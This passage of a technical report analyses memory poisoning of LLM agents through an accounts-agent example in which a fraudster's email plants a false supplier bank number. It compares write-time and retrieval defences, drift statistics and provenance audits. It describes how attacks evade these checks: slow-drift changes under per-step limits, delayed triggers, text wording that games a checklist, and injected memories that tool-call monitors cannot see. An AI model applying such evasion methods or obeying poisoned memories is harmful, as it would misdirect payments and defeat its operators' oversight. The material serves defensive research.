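where C is the average for sensitivity and source trust, and N is the average for contradiction, instruction, verifiability and justification. The code rejects a memory with F below 0.4. A second model then examines the scores and the source details for signs that the memory's text manipulated the first model.

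A fraudster could redirect a payment by sending a new bank account number for a supplier, so S₃ should reject the number. S₃ should also reject a new number from a genuine supplier that has changed banks, because the two messages may have identical content. The agent then needs to get the correct number from another source.

The table shows results for the politely worded attacks, which were harder to detect. The middle column is an injection rate, and the last column is the end-to-end success rate.

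| Policy | Attacks stored, without the retrieval screen | Attacks that succeeded, with the screen |
|---|---|---|
| S₁ | Nearly all with Gemini-2.5-Flash, about 97% with GPT-5.4-mini and 80% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Similar to S₂ |
| S₂ | 70–84% with Gemini and as low as 71% with GPT-5.4-mini; little change with DeepSeek | Similar to S₁ |
| S₃ | 15% on average with these three models, but 77% with Llama 3.1 8B | Below 12% on average with these three models, 20% with Llama |

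S₃ clearly works better than the other policies if a capable model applies it. The benefit of adding the screen to S₃ is less clear. If agents acted on 60% of the attacks that S₃ let through, as they did without defences, the end-to-end rate would be 15% × 60% = 9% even without the screen. For Llama, which struggled with the checklist, the screen seems to have stopped many attacks that the policy missed.

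The defenses reduced usefulness only slightly in the study's own tests, where agents had to recall facts from the simulated week, including facts that had changed, and carry out related tasks. On the A-Mem memory design, overlap with the reference answers fell by 0.01–0.04 with most models under S₃ or with the screen. Llama's score fell more because, under S₁, it blocked good and bad memories indiscriminately. ExpeL also tended to do worse as the policies became stricter.

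According to the study, the weights were chosen by intuition and the attackers did not know about the defence. An attacker who did know might word a message to score well on the checklist. The low success rates were therefore measured only against attackers who weren't trying to evade AM-Sentry.

### A trust score can be confidently wrong

In January 2026, Sunil and colleagues tested a defence that gives every proposed memory a trust score from 0 to 1. The score reflects whether the agent's code is safe and relevant, whether its answer matches the known correct one, and whether the text contains typical poisoning phrases. The defence stores only high-scoring entries, lowers their scores as they age, and filters them again at retrieval.

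The defence failed in opposite ways with two models, each of which served as both agent and guard:

| | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini-2.0-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed memories | 23 | 151 |
| Rejected | 23, with scores of 0–0.4 | 69, with scores of 0.28–0.40 |
| Accepted | 0 | 82, all with a score of 1.0 |
| Poisoned entries among those accepted | 0 | 54 |

With GPT-4o-mini, the memory contained no poisoned entries because it was empty. With Gemini, about two-thirds of the stored entries were poisoned. All of the poisoned entries had the maximum score, so the filter at retrieval would have removed none of them.

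Sunil and colleagues recommend calibrating the threshold carefully, but that could not have helped in the Gemini run. No entry scored between 0.40 and 1.0, so any threshold in that range would have accepted the same 54 poisoned entries. The scores themselves were wrong because they measured the model's confidence more than the safety of the content. Their more promising suggestion is to check any redirection, such as a claim that one patient's data has moved to another's file, against a database that the attacker can't alter.

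The attacks in this study came from users, not from a connector, and the tests were small. The defence could also compare answers with the correct ones in the test data, which an accounts department would not have.

### Write-time defences in MemPoison

Gao and colleagues compared twelve defences across their ten models. The table shows how often agents still gave the attacker's intended response with some of these defences in place.

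| Defence | All attacks | One harmful entry | Entries harmful in combination | Delayed instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.55% | 45.37% | 51.73% | 76.72% |
| Consistency check | 20.09% | 4.77% | 22.54% | 27.80% |
| Novelty filter | 43.39% | 41.07% | 20.41% | 54.07% |
| Model as judge | 17.84% | 12.11% | 22.42% | 19.23% |
| PromptGuard, an injection classifier | 27.65% | 12.57% | 30.38% | 35.11% |
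| Memory sanitisation | 27.27% | 8.36% | 29.80% | 36.99% |
| Source weighting at retrieval | 52.42% | 43.70% | 17.04% | 71.79% |
| Consistency, novelty and source weighting together | 10.7% | 3.94% | 11.64% | 14.16% |

The consistency check compares a proposed memory with trusted ones already in the store. Its risk score is

min(1, 0.45a + 0.35s + 0.20u),

where a is the overlap in wording, s is 1 if a detail such as an email address differs, and u is 1 if the text contains words such as "update" or "replace". It rejects anything above 0.58. Suppose the check also covers account numbers, and the fraudster's email has a wording overlap of 0.5 with the genuine entry. An email that calls the new number an update scores 0.225 + 0.35 + 0.20 = 0.775, and the check rejects it. Without the update language it scores 0.575 and just passes. If the agent has no earlier entry for the supplier, there is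 nothing to contradict and the email passes easily.

Combined and delayed attacks are harder to stop at write time because each entry can look reasonable when the agent saves it. For example, a filter may check the first of three messages about a supplier's accounts before the third has arrived. With write-time defences running, planted delayed instructions still influenced the agent's answer in about 47% of cases, compared with 26% for single harmful entries.

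Perplexity filtering, a popular defense against other attacks, performed badly. It rejects text to which a language model assigns low probability. Web addresses and configuration values often fall into this category, so the filter can block harmless ones while letting a well-written lie through. The plain version of the filter left the corruption rate at 58.64% and cut accuracy on clean tasks from 94.40% to 61.28%.

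The other defences kept clean accuracy at about 93–94%, but the clean runs contained only background information and no later updates. They therefore provide little evidence of what happens when a filter rejects a genuine change. For defences with adjustable thresholds, Gao and colleagues aimed to keep 85% of harmless memories. At the base rate used above, a filter that discards the other 15% would lose nearly 15,000 genuine memories out of 100,000 candidates to stop at most 100 poisoned ones.

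### Screening entries at retrieval

Screening at retrieval has an advantage over a write policy because it can take the user's request into account. It can also compare entries saved on different days. The simplest version, source weighting, reorders the search results. Gao and colleagues multiplied each entry's relevance by a weight: 1.0 for background information, 0.7 for user input, 0.4 for tool results and 0.3 for messages from other agents. An email (a tool result) with a relevance of 0.9 would score 0.36, below a clerk's note (user input) with a relevance of 0.6, which would score 0.42.

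The weighting greatly reduced attacks that need several entries, since the agent retrieved only three at a time and losing one could make the attack fail. It barely affected attacks that need only one. If the fraudster's email is the only entry about the supplier's account, it can still rank first even with its score lowered.

AM-Sentry's screen uses a model to judge each retrieved entry. It removes entries that are irrelevant to the request, contradict trusted information, or come from an untrusted outside source and make unverifiable claims. It also removes instructions unless their source is trusted. With S₂ or S₃, the screen receives the source and type labels that the write policy produced. An accurate label would help it drop the fraudster's number on 27 March, but a label that wrongly identified the sender as the supplier could lead it to keep the number.

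A-MemGuard, which Wei and colleagues proposed in 2025, compares the lines of reasoning that related memories support and treats one that departs from the consensus as suspicious. If an accounts agent has stored five similar invoice runs and only one includes a transfer to an extra account, that run stands out.

*When Agents Remember Too Much* objects that this doesn't work for factual memories, which contain no reasoning to compare. The objection is convincing for the accounts agent, which has stored one account number and no reasoning behind it. Consensus could also mislead the agent if an attacker planted several matching records or if the agent copied a poisoned one. Sunil and colleagues point out that A-MemGuard also needs direct access to the memory system, which a company that rents an agent may not have.

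A company can also inspect stored entries before the agent retrieves them. Dash and colleagues suggest checking entries against what the agent is authorised to store, which actions it may take and which outside addresses it may contact. This does not require a list of known attacks, but they report no test of how well it works.

### OWASP's Agent Memory Guard

Agent Memory Guard is an open-source program that runs several of these checks between an agent and its memory. Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard* describes it as the reference implementation for ASI06. It is still at an early stage, and OWASP's *Other Projects* lists it as an incubator project.

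The program runs every read and write through a set of detectors. According to OWASP, they look for signs of prompt injection, leaked passwords or personal data, changes to protected fields, entries of unusual size and unusually rapid changes. The company writes a policy that assigns each finding one of four actions: allow the entry, redact part of it, quarantine it or block it. In OWASP's example policy, anything that no rule covers is allowed. The program also saves snapshots of the memory so the company can restore an earlier state.

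For fields that should never change, the program stores a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the contents. If somebody edits the field without going through the program, the fingerprint no longer matches. This could expose a direct attack on the store, such as the script that overwrote Claude Code's memory files, unless the attacker could also replace the fingerprint.

The package page for version 0.2.2 gives no detection or false-alarm rates. OWASP planned to add machine-learning anomaly detection, and protection for stores that agents search by meaning, in a version scheduled for the third quarter of 2026. The listed detectors suggest that version 0.2.2, like the input filters, would catch commands better than plausible facts.

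The accounts department could still store each supplier's account number in a protected field, so that an email could not cause the agent to overwrite it. The agent would also have to ignore any other account number in its free-text notes, and somebody would have to verify each protected number before entering it.

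## How can drift signals point to one tenant or session?

Some poisoned entries will get past filters and write policies, and the provider can find them only through their effects. A false account number, for example, changes which entries agents retrieve and where they send money. Either change may be a drift signal, which is a measurable departure from baseline behaviour. But a provider that monitors only the service as a whole can miss a serious change in one tenant, because data from the other tenants' sessions obscures it.

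### What a provider can measure

The table lists five places to look for drift, with an example of each for the accounts agent.

| Where to measure | What to count | When the fraud could first affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Connector content | Emails that contain bank details or come from new senders | 2 March |
| New memory entries | Entries saved per session, by source and subject | 2 March |
| Retrieved entries | How often sessions retrieve each entry, and how old it is | 27 March |
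| Tool calls | Which tools the agent calls, in what order and with what destinations | 27 March |
| Outputs | Sessions that name a payee account missing from the supplier file | 27 March |

The first two could give more than three weeks' warning, but one more email about bank details is hard to notice in a busy inbox. The last three come closer to the harm, so they leave less time to prevent it.

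Some memory writes happen without a save request appearing in the conversation, for example when an agent saves a memory during compaction. *MemoryDojo* finds new entries by comparing snapshots of the memory store from before and after a session, and a provider could do the same. The benchmark then searches for a known attack text, but a provider would have only a list of new entries, most of them harmless.

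### Log fields that link a signal to its source

CoSAI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), guidance from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, lists twelve attributes to log. These matter most for finding the source of a drift signal:

- `session_id`, which it groups with `trace_id`, connects events from different parts of the system to one session.
- `retrieved_docs` records the documents that the agent fetched. A provider should record the identifiers of retrieved memory entries in the same way.
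- `tool_calls` records the tools that the agent used.
- `drift_metrics` records changes in the distribution of inputs or outputs.
- `timestamp`, `identity` and `model_name/version` show when something happened, which person or machine account was responsible, and which model was running.

The list has no field for the tenant, the connector version or memory writes, so the provider must log all three. `identity` is a poor substitute for a tenant field if one machine account serves several customers. Without the connector version, nobody can check whether the affected sessions share a software update.

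The version number alone would miss any change the developer made without updating it. A fingerprint of the tool descriptions and response format would catch some of these changes but would also flag harmless edits. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (2026) tests monitors for both problems. Its benchmark has 281 real or generated changes to things that agents' skills depend on, such as web addresses, response formats and login methods. It also has pairs in which the text changes but the skill still works, so a monitor that flags every edit does badly.

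CoSAI also advises companies to set clear alert thresholds and calibrate their baselines, but its list of log fields gives no threshold for drift. A provider should therefore keep the raw events as well as the calculated `drift_metrics`, so that it can later recount the events by tenant, connector or entry to test a suspicion.

### One poisoned tenant among 200

Suppose a provider runs the accounts agent for 200 tenants, each with 500 sessions a day. Normally 1% of sessions refer to a payee account that isn't in the tenant's supplier file, which is about five sessions a day for each tenant and 1,000 across the service. One day, one tenant has 55 such sessions, and the others have their usual number.

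A z-score compares the increase with ordinary random variation:

z = (x − np) / √(np(1 − p)),

where x is the number of flagged sessions, n is the number of sessions and p is the normal rate. For the tenant, the expected number is 5 and the random variation (the standard deviation) is √(500 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 2.2, so z is 50 / 2.2, or about 22. For the whole service, the expected number is 1,000 and the standard deviation is about 31. The same 50 extra sessions give a z of only 1.6, which chance alone would exceed about one day in 18.

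The formula assumes that sessions are independent, which is optimistic because a clerk who enters a batch of new suppliers can produce ten flagged sessions in an hour. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) suggests looking for a change in what normally follows earlier events, because successive interactions with a model depend on one another. A simpler precaution is to calculate the standard deviation from the tenant's own daily history. If it were 6 instead of 2.2, z would fall to about 8, which is still a clear alarm.

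If the false number entered only one payment on 27 March, the tenant would have six flagged sessions instead of five, and z would be about 0.4. Drift statistics can find an entry that affects many sessions, but to catch one large fraudulent payment, the company has to check the payment itself.

### A faulty connector shared by every tenant

Tenant baselines can hide a problem that affects a small share of every tenant's sessions. Suppose the provider releases a new version of its mail connector to a tenth of each tenant's sessions. The new version sometimes returns an old quoted message as if it were new, and among the sessions that use it, the share that name an unlisted account rises from 1% to 2%.

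The table compares this case with the poisoned tenant. In the first case, the poisoned tenant's extra sessions are assumed to be spread evenly across connector versions.

| Sessions grouped by | Expected | Poisoned tenant: observed | z | Faulty connector: observed | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affected tenant | 5 | 55 | 22.5 | 5.5 on average | 0.2 |
| Whole service | 1,000 | 1,050 | 1.6 | 1,100 | 3.2 |
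| New connector version | 100 | 105 | 0.5 | 200 | 10.1 |

With the faulty connector, each tenant sees one extra flagged session every other day, which nobody would investigate. The total across the service might raise an alarm, but it takes grouping the sessions by version to identify the connector. Only the provider can make this comparison, since a company that rents the agent sees only its own sessions.

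The gradual release also helps, because the provider can compare sessions on the new version with sessions on the old version from the same day. If every session switched at once, the provider could compare only before and after, and anything else that changed that day could have caused the difference.

### Measuring a change in distribution

Many signals have more than two possible values. New memory entries, for example, may come from clerks, emails, files or other tools. The population stability index (PSI) measures how far such a mix has moved from its baseline:

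PSI = Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ) ln(aᵢ / bᵢ),

where bᵢ is the baseline share of category i and aᵢ is its current share. PSI is zero if nothing has changed. A common rule of thumb from credit scoring treats values below 0.1 as stable and values above 0.25 as a major change. Nobody derived those limits from poisoned agents.

For the poisoned tenant, the share of sessions involving unlisted accounts rises from 1% to 11%. PSI is 0.10 × ln(11) + (−0.10) × ln(0.89/0.99), or about 0.25, just reaching the upper limit. If the share had risen to only 5%, PSI would be about 0.07 and the tenant would count as stable under the rule of thumb, even though z would be about 9. PSI is therefore a poor alarm for rare events, and most harmful events are rare.

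PSI also ignores sample size, so one flagged session out of 20 gives the same value as 25 out of 500. If a category was empty in the baseline, the formula is undefined unless someone adds a small constant, whose size then determines the result. If an attacker replaces one unlisted account with another, PSI stays at zero. It is more useful for broad shifts, such as a tenant whose memory used to come mainly from clerks and now comes mainly from email.

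### Adding up a slow change

A cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, carries small excesses forward from one day to the next. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025) uses a one-sided version for groups of interacting agents. In the notation of the tenant example, it is

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + xₜ − μ − k),

where xₜ is today's count, μ is the normal count and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. The test raises an alarm when C reaches a threshold h.

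Suppose the tenant's flagged sessions rise from five a day to seven. The daily z-score averages only 0.9, so a daily test would rarely detect the change. With k = 1 and h = 11, C grows by an average of 7 − 5 − 1 = 1 a day and reaches the threshold after about 11 days. Under normal conditions, C tends to fall by 1 a day, which keeps it near zero. The jump to 55 would trigger an alarm on the first day.

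CUSUM also shows roughly when the change began. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026), which applies the test to hostile prompts, describes the standard method of going back to the last reset. For a tenant, that is the last day C was zero. An investigator could start with the memory entries that sessions began retrieving around then.

The test is weak against isolated events. A poisoned entry that affects one payment a month adds almost nothing to C before ordinary days bring C back to zero. An attack that adds only one flagged session a day exactly matches the allowance, so C has no steady upward trend. CUSUM can also mistake a seasonal pattern for drift. If clerks add many suppliers at the end of each month, μ has to be calculated from the same point in earlier months.

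The choice of h determines how many false alarms the provider has to investigate. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) measures this by the average run length, the mean number of normal steps before a false alarm. An average run length of 100 corresponds to a false-alarm rate of 1% per step. If each step carried an independent 1% risk, about 26% of harmless 30-step sessions would raise at least one alarm. False alarms also add up across tenants. To get only one a month from 200 tenants with daily tests, the provider needs an average run length of about 6,000 days for each tenant.

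### Small tenants and simultaneous tests

A z-score misleads when the expected count is very low. For a tenant with 20 sessions a day, the expected count might be 0.2 flagged sessions. Two in one day give a z of about 4, which would happen about once in a lifetime under a normal distribution. The exact binomial probability of two or more is 1.7%, or about one day in 59. With 50 tenants of this size, a z threshold of 4 would produce a false alarm on most days.

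For small tenants, the provider should use the exact probability and count over longer periods. If a small tenant's rate rose from 1% to 11%, it would have about 11 flagged sessions in five days instead of the usual one. Counting over longer periods delays detection by several days, though, and a fraudster may need only one payment. Grouping similar small tenants can reveal a campaign against all of them, but it dilutes the signal from an attack on one, just as the service total does.

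Running many tests produces false alarms even when tenants are large. If the alarm triggers at z above 3, a tenant with 500 sessions sets it off with 12 or more flagged sessions. By exact calculation, chance alone produces that many on about 0.5% of days, so a provider with 200 such tenants would get roughly one false alarm a day. Raising the threshold to 15 sessions reduces this to about one every 24 days. If the provider tracks ten equally rare signals, a threshold of 17 keeps false alarms to about one every 29 days.

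A jump to 55 easily passes any of these thresholds, so correcting for many tests barely reduces the chance of detecting a large attack. A tenant that rises only to 13 or 14 would fall below a stricter threshold, but CUSUM could still detect it after a few days.

### Baselines that already contain the attack

All of these tests assume a clean baseline. If the provider starts measuring after the poisoned entry is in use, the tenant's normal rate appears to be 11%, and 55 flagged sessions give a z of zero. The first alarm might come when somebody deletes the entry and the count falls to five, a z of about −7, so a sudden improvement is worth investigating.

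An attack can become part of a rolling baseline within weeks. Suppose the provider compares each day with the previous 30, and the tenant stays at 55 flagged sessions a day. After ten days, the average rises to about 22 and z falls from 22 to about 7. After 20 days, the average is about 38 and z is 2.8, so an alarm set at 3 stops although nobody has fixed the problem. Excluding days with unresolved alarms from the baseline prevents this if the first day raised an alarm.

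Self-adjusting thresholds have a similar weakness. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* adjusts the threshold to keep the long-run alarm rate at a level the designer chooses. The printed update rule seems to have an inequality reversed. It raises the threshold after every step without an alarm, so from an ordinary starting point the threshold would keep rising until alarms almost stopped. Even with the rule corrected, a threshold that kept adapting during an attack would rise until the higher count no longer triggered alarms.

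A fixed baseline from an audited period is safer, although it needs updating when the business changes. Another option is to compare the tenant with similar ones, since 11% stands out if other accounts departments have 1%. That comparison fails when a shared connector has affected all of them.

The provider can also keep the requests the same and change only the memory, so that changes in the users' work don't affect the result. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) measures how safety changes as an agent accumulates memories by repeating the same test requests after the agent has processed different amounts of material. A provider could ask the accounts agent for the same ten suppliers' details each week, using a copy of its memory and with payments disabled. A changed answer would need an explanation even if the daily counts looked normal, but the test covers only those ten suppliers.

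### Slow and delayed attacks in the Calgary study

Checks on single steps can miss slow-drift and backdoor-trigger attacks until their effects appear in later interactions. A researcher at the University of Regina and Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary examined this using 2,614 simulated attack trajectories, each a sequence of steps by an agent with memory. The study also covered chain poisoning and policy rewriting. The Regina researcher describes it in Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories*.

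In a slow-drift attack, each change can be too small to look suspicious. Suppose an agent remembers that invoices above £1,000 need a second signature, and ten successive messages each raise the remembered limit by 10%. A check that allows changes of up to 15% from the previous value passes all ten, and the limit ends at about £2,594. The same check against the original £1,000 would have raised an alarm at the second message.

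A backdoor trigger leaves the agent's behaviour normal until a particular request arrives, so a check just after the write finds the agent working properly. Even then, the harmful step can look like ordinary use of a trusted memory, so a monitor has to connect it with the earlier write to recognise the attack. Gao and colleagues found that write-time filters miss delayed attacks for the same reason.

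The longer version of the article in Stuff adds that some attacks looked more worrying at one stage and less worrying at the next before they took effect. During the quieter stage, CUSUM can return to zero, and an analyst may close an alarm because the agent seems to have recovered. The article explains how these attacks escape detection, but it gives no detection or false-alarm rates, so it does not show how many of them monitoring over a longer period would catch.

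### Published tests of drift detectors

Published detectors mostly judge a single run of an agent, and their scores are hard to convert into alarms per day. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how researchers test these detectors, reports that attacks made up about half of the test data for TraceAegis and 38.7% for Agent-Sentry. Attacks are far rarer in real services, so a smaller share of alarms is real, as with input filters. Recall at a fixed false-alarm rate is more useful to a provider, and according to the review, LlamaFirewall reports recall at a 1% false-alarm rate.

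The review also describes a detector that counts only calls to tools that appeared in its training data, so it counts zero calls in a session that uses only new tools. An update that renames a connector's tools could have the same effect, which is another reason to log the connector's version.

*Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) runs four existing monitors on the same trajectories with their default settings. It reports their false-alarm rates on harmless runs but doesn't set the monitors to the same rate, which it describes as a limit on what the comparison can explain. A trajectory counts as an alarm if a monitor flags it at any point, so a long harmless run has more chances to be flagged than a short one.

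*DriftNet* (2026) trains and tests its detector on 12,536 synthetic trajectories, including harmless messages that resemble attacks and cases in which the agent obeys an instruction several steps after reading it. The delayed cases are good tests of a delay within one run, but they don't cover the accounts agent's 25-day gap, where the write and the payment belong to different sessions.

*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) comes closer to the methods above. It builds a model of healthy runs, applies CUSUM to several aspects of the agent's behaviour, and returns the agent to an earlier checkpoint if an alarm occurs before it delivers its answer. It needs no examples of attacks, but the runs used to build the model must be healthy, so a poisoned baseline would be a problem here too.

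Other figures give little help in setting a threshold:

- *Remembering More, Risking More* reports that a check at retrieval caught 97.0% and 98.4% of risky cases in two tests. Those are recall figures, which don't show how many harmless retrievals it would flag.
- *Nautilus Compass* (2026) tests a detector of changes in an agent's persona on 100 handwritten prompts. Even with no false alarms on 100 harmless prompts, the true rate could be as high as 3%, or 3,000 alarms a day on the service in the example.
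- *Agent Drift* (2026) reports detectable drift after a median of 73 interactions, but the number comes from a simulation of 847 workflows and not from agents in use.

The case for using tenant baselines to find poisoned memories therefore rests on the arithmetic above and general guidance such as CoSAI's. A provider would have to measure its own false-alarm rate by running the tests on past logs without sending alerts, and its detection rate by planting harmless test entries.

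### From a tenant to a session and an entry

After an alarm on a tenant, an investigator has 55 flagged sessions, about five of which would have been flagged anyway. The investigator then compares the entries these sessions retrieved with those retrieved by the tenant's other 445 sessions. If 48 of the 55 retrieved the same note about the packaging supplier, and only three of the other 445 did, the note becomes the main suspect. The investigator can then use the record of memory writes to trace the note to the session of 2 March that created it.

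The order of tool calls can also help identify suspicious sessions. In *Forensic Trajectory Signatures for Agent Memory Poisoning Detection*, Leong (2026) studied attacks that make an agent send data to an address stored in its memory. The agent had to call its memory tool before its email tool, a sequence that rarely occurred in sessions without a leak. Leong limits the finding to agents that retrieve such addresses through visible tool calls. An agent that loads its whole memory at the start makes no such call. An accounts agent that looks up a supplier before every payment would show a similar sequence during normal use.

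When several entries appear together in all the flagged sessions, counting cannot separate them. *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an airline-booking agent that retrieves five memories. One looks suspicious by several measures, including unusual wording, but does no harm. The attacker's payment address is in a second memory that looks routine, and only neutralising that one stops the agent from leaking the user's credentials.

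Pan and colleagues test one memory at a time. They return the agent to its state just before an action, rewrite one retrieved entry to remove anything suspicious, and let the agent continue. If the harm disappears, that entry probably caused it. Testing five entries requires five extra runs, which is too slow while a user is waiting. They therefore do the replays in advance and use the results to train a smaller model, which estimates the risk of each entry before the agent acts.

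The rewriting step is a weak point for the accounts agent. The model that does the rewriting is told to remove harmful directions or associations and keep harmless facts. A false account number looks like a harmless fact, so the model could leave it in place, and the entry would wrongly pass the replay. An investigator who already suspects the note could instead remove the whole note and rerun the payment in a test system.

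## Can an audit trace a wrong output to a poisoned memory?

An audit can trace a wrong payment to a stored note, and the note to an email, if the provider logged what the agent retrieved and where each memory entry came from. A list of the tools the agent called is usually not enough. Somebody also has to notice that the payment is wrong. An output audit is meant to catch such errors by checking the agent's answers or actions against an independent record or rule.

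### Five kinds of output audit

| Audit | What the accounts department would do | Cost | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with a system of record | Compare every payee account with the supplier file | Low once automated, but somebody has to keep the file correct | Outputs with no matching record, and errors in the record |
| Fixed test questions | Ask for the same ten suppliers' details each week | Ten runs a week, plus updates to the expected answers | Entries that those questions never retrieve |
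| Replay | Repeat a session with and without a suspect entry | Several runs per entry, and a saved copy of the session's state | Harm that several copies of the same entry can each cause |
| Second model as judge | Have another model review each output | At least one more model call per output | Errors in any source that the judge shares with the agent |
| Human sampling | Have a clerk review a random selection | Staff time for each output | Rare faults and plausible ones |

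For account numbers, comparison with the supplier file is the best of these, because the file doesn't depend on the agent's memory. The file loses that advantage if the agent can update it or a clerk copies the new bank details into it from the fraudster's email.

A second model that judges the agent's output can be much less independent than it looks. If the judge reads the agent's memory, the false note appears to confirm the payment. A shared store misled the reviewing agent in the same way in Shen and colleagues' tests. A judge that sees only the payment and the agent's explanation can check only whether they agree, and here they would. To catch the error, the judge needs the supplier file, but simple software can compare the payment with that file using less computation. A judge is more useful for outputs that have no exact record to match, such as a letter about a disputed invoice.

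### How many outputs to sample

If a fault affects a share p of outputs, a random sample of n has a 95% chance of including at least one faulty output when

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≥ 0.95, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

For a fault that affects 1% of outputs, n is 298.1, so the sample needs 299 outputs. At five minutes each, the review takes about 25 hours. This sample size assumes the reviewer recognises every fault. A reviewer who recognises only 80% needs to check 373 outputs. If the reviewer finds no faults in the 299 outputs, the company can be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%, but not that it is zero.

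Rare triggers make random sampling impractical. If a fault affects one output in 1,000, a reviewer needs a sample of 2,995 to have a 95% chance of catching it at least once. A tenant with 500 sessions a day has about 15,000 a month. If only one of those contains a fraudulent payment, a sample of 299 has about a 2% chance of including it, and the reviewer would have to check 14,250 sessions to raise that chance to 95%.

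The company can do better by choosing what to review. If the agent made 40 payments that month to accounts it had never paid before, a clerk could check all 40 in less than four hours. But no output audit, however large the sample, can find a delayed instruction before it takes effect.

### The path from a memory to an action

Once the company has found a wrong payment, it needs to know which memory, if any, led to it. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (Leong, 2026) represents a session as a retrieval-to-action provenance graph. Its nodes are writes to memory, retrievals, processing steps and outside actions. Each node has a type, a time and a flag for whether it produced a logged tool call. An arrow runs from one node to a later one that used its output. For the accounts agent, the path runs from the saved note to its retrieval, then to the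 prepared payment and the transfer.

A retrieval is observable if the agent has to call a logged memory tool, and implicit if the surrounding software adds the memory to the context without such a call. An attacker can evade a monitor that reads only tool calls if any route from the stored text to the harmful action has no observable retrieval.

Leong tested this with attacks that made agents send information to an outside address. When the agent could get the address only through a memory tool, it retrieved from memory before taking the harmful action in all 289 successful attacks. The tests covered four models, two ways of retrieving memories, and two ways of sending data out (email and document sharing). Leong admits that the result is close to true by definition, since the agent had no other way to get the address. The 289 successes also came from only 87 configurations, and repeated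 runs of one configuration tend to behave alike. When counted by configuration, no preregistered set of tests was large enough to rule out a 10% exception rate.

Tool-call logs don't show retrieval when the software inserts memories without a tool call. With GPT-4.1, a classifier that checks tool-call sequences flagged all 39 successful attacks in which the agent called a memory tool, but none of the 57 in which the software inserted the retrieved text. The two setups also used different agent frameworks, but the second had no retrieval call for the classifier to detect.

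Providers can make automatic retrievals visible to investigators by logging them with OpenTelemetry, a widely used standard for recording what software does. The standard already defines retrieval and memory operations as separate types of record.

### The detector that failed

In Leong's poisoned sessions, a classifier that looked for a memory retrieval followed by an outgoing email distinguished successful attacks from failed ones very well, but harmless sessions often contain the same sequence. In 4,160 harmless sessions with 13 models, the classifier flagged 24.7% when retrieval was optional and 57.6% when the instructions required it. Even at the lower rate, only one alarm in 26 would be real if 1% of sessions were attacks.

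Leong earlier recommended the sequence as a first filter, followed by a check on the recipient, but has now withdrawn that advice. When agents emailed real outside contacts such as clients and auditors, the two checks together still flagged 58 of 129 legitimate emails.

The sequence doesn't show that an attack worked, either. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1-mini each produced it in all 20 attack runs, but neither sent anything to the attacker's address.

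### Identical logs with different causes

A tool-call log records the graph's nodes but not its arrows. Leong gives the example of two harmful sessions whose logs both list a memory lookup, a draft and a sent email. In one, the lookup returned the poisoned rule. In the other, it returned an unrelated fact, and the rule that caused the harm had entered the context automatically. In the tests, the agent also looked up stored facts before sending in 12 of 40 successful attacks with automatically supplied text, and nearly all of those facts were unrelated to the attack.

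A harmless session can leave the same log too. Suppose two clerks each ask the accounts agent for a payment, and both logs list a memory search, an opened invoice and a payment. In one session, the search returned the false account number and the agent used it. In the other, the search returned a note about invoice formats, and the agent took the correct number from the invoice. To tell them apart, the provider has to log:

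- the text of each retrieved entry, or a hash of it, with the entry's identifier;
- the entry's source, such as the identifier and sender of the email it came from;
- its parent entries, meaning any older memories the agent used to write it;
- the values the agent passed to each tool, including the account number in the payment.

Recording an entry's parents matters because poison can spread to new entries, as it did in *MemoryDojo*. Without that record, a newer entry looks like the agent's own experience.

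One of Leong's repeat experiments shows why it helps to log the text that agents save to memory. The original logs recorded that agents had often saved something before sending data out, but not what they had saved. Leong repeated the runs with the saved text logged, and in all 37 successful attacks that contained such a save, the text was the attacker's. A save followed by sending data out was still a poor alarm on its own, because 22 of 33 harmless sessions also contained that sequence.

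A complete record of retrieved text does not prove that the agent relied on it. In another test, the software retrieved a poisoned example and typically ranked it first. GPT-4.1 followed the example in all 60 meeting follow-up runs but in none of the 60 compliance report runs. Logs of both tasks would show the poisoned example in the context. An account number is easier to trace than an instruction because an investigator can match the digits in the payment with those in the note. But if a forged invoice in the same context contained the same digits, the investigator could not tell from the match which one the agent had used.

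### What the wider provenance record contains

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 71 works on recording and explaining what agents do. Its scheme separates the things an agent handles, such as emails, memory entries and answers, from the things it does, such as retrievals and tool calls. It defines nine relations between them, grouped into four families.

| Family | Relations | Question about the wrong payment | How to answer it |
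|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural | Use, generate, update | Did the session read the note, and which session wrote it? | Mostly from the log |
| Derivation | Derive | Did the number in the note come from the email? | Compare the two texts and their write records |
| Causal | Trigger, depend on | Would the payment have been different without the note? | Usually by changing the note and replaying the session |
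| Support | Support, contradict, invalidate | Did the agent have good grounds for believing the number? | Compare it with the supplier file, and check who may change an account and when |

The causal and support relations are easy to confuse, but a false memory can cause a payment without justifying it. The order of events is not a relation in this scheme, because one step can follow another without depending on it.

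Each relation should also carry a label showing whether the software logged it directly, a person or model inferred it later, or the agent declared it. The survey treats declarations as the weakest evidence. If the accounts agent says it used the supplier's confirmed account, that doesn't prove it did, since a model can act on a memory it never mentions.

### How accurately can a model find the cause?

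The simplest way to look for the cause of a wrong output is to give the log to a model and ask which step went wrong. The usual measure of success is step accuracy, which *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines as the probability of identifying the exact step at which the decisive mistake first occurred. Agent accuracy is easier to achieve because the method only has to name the right agent in a group.

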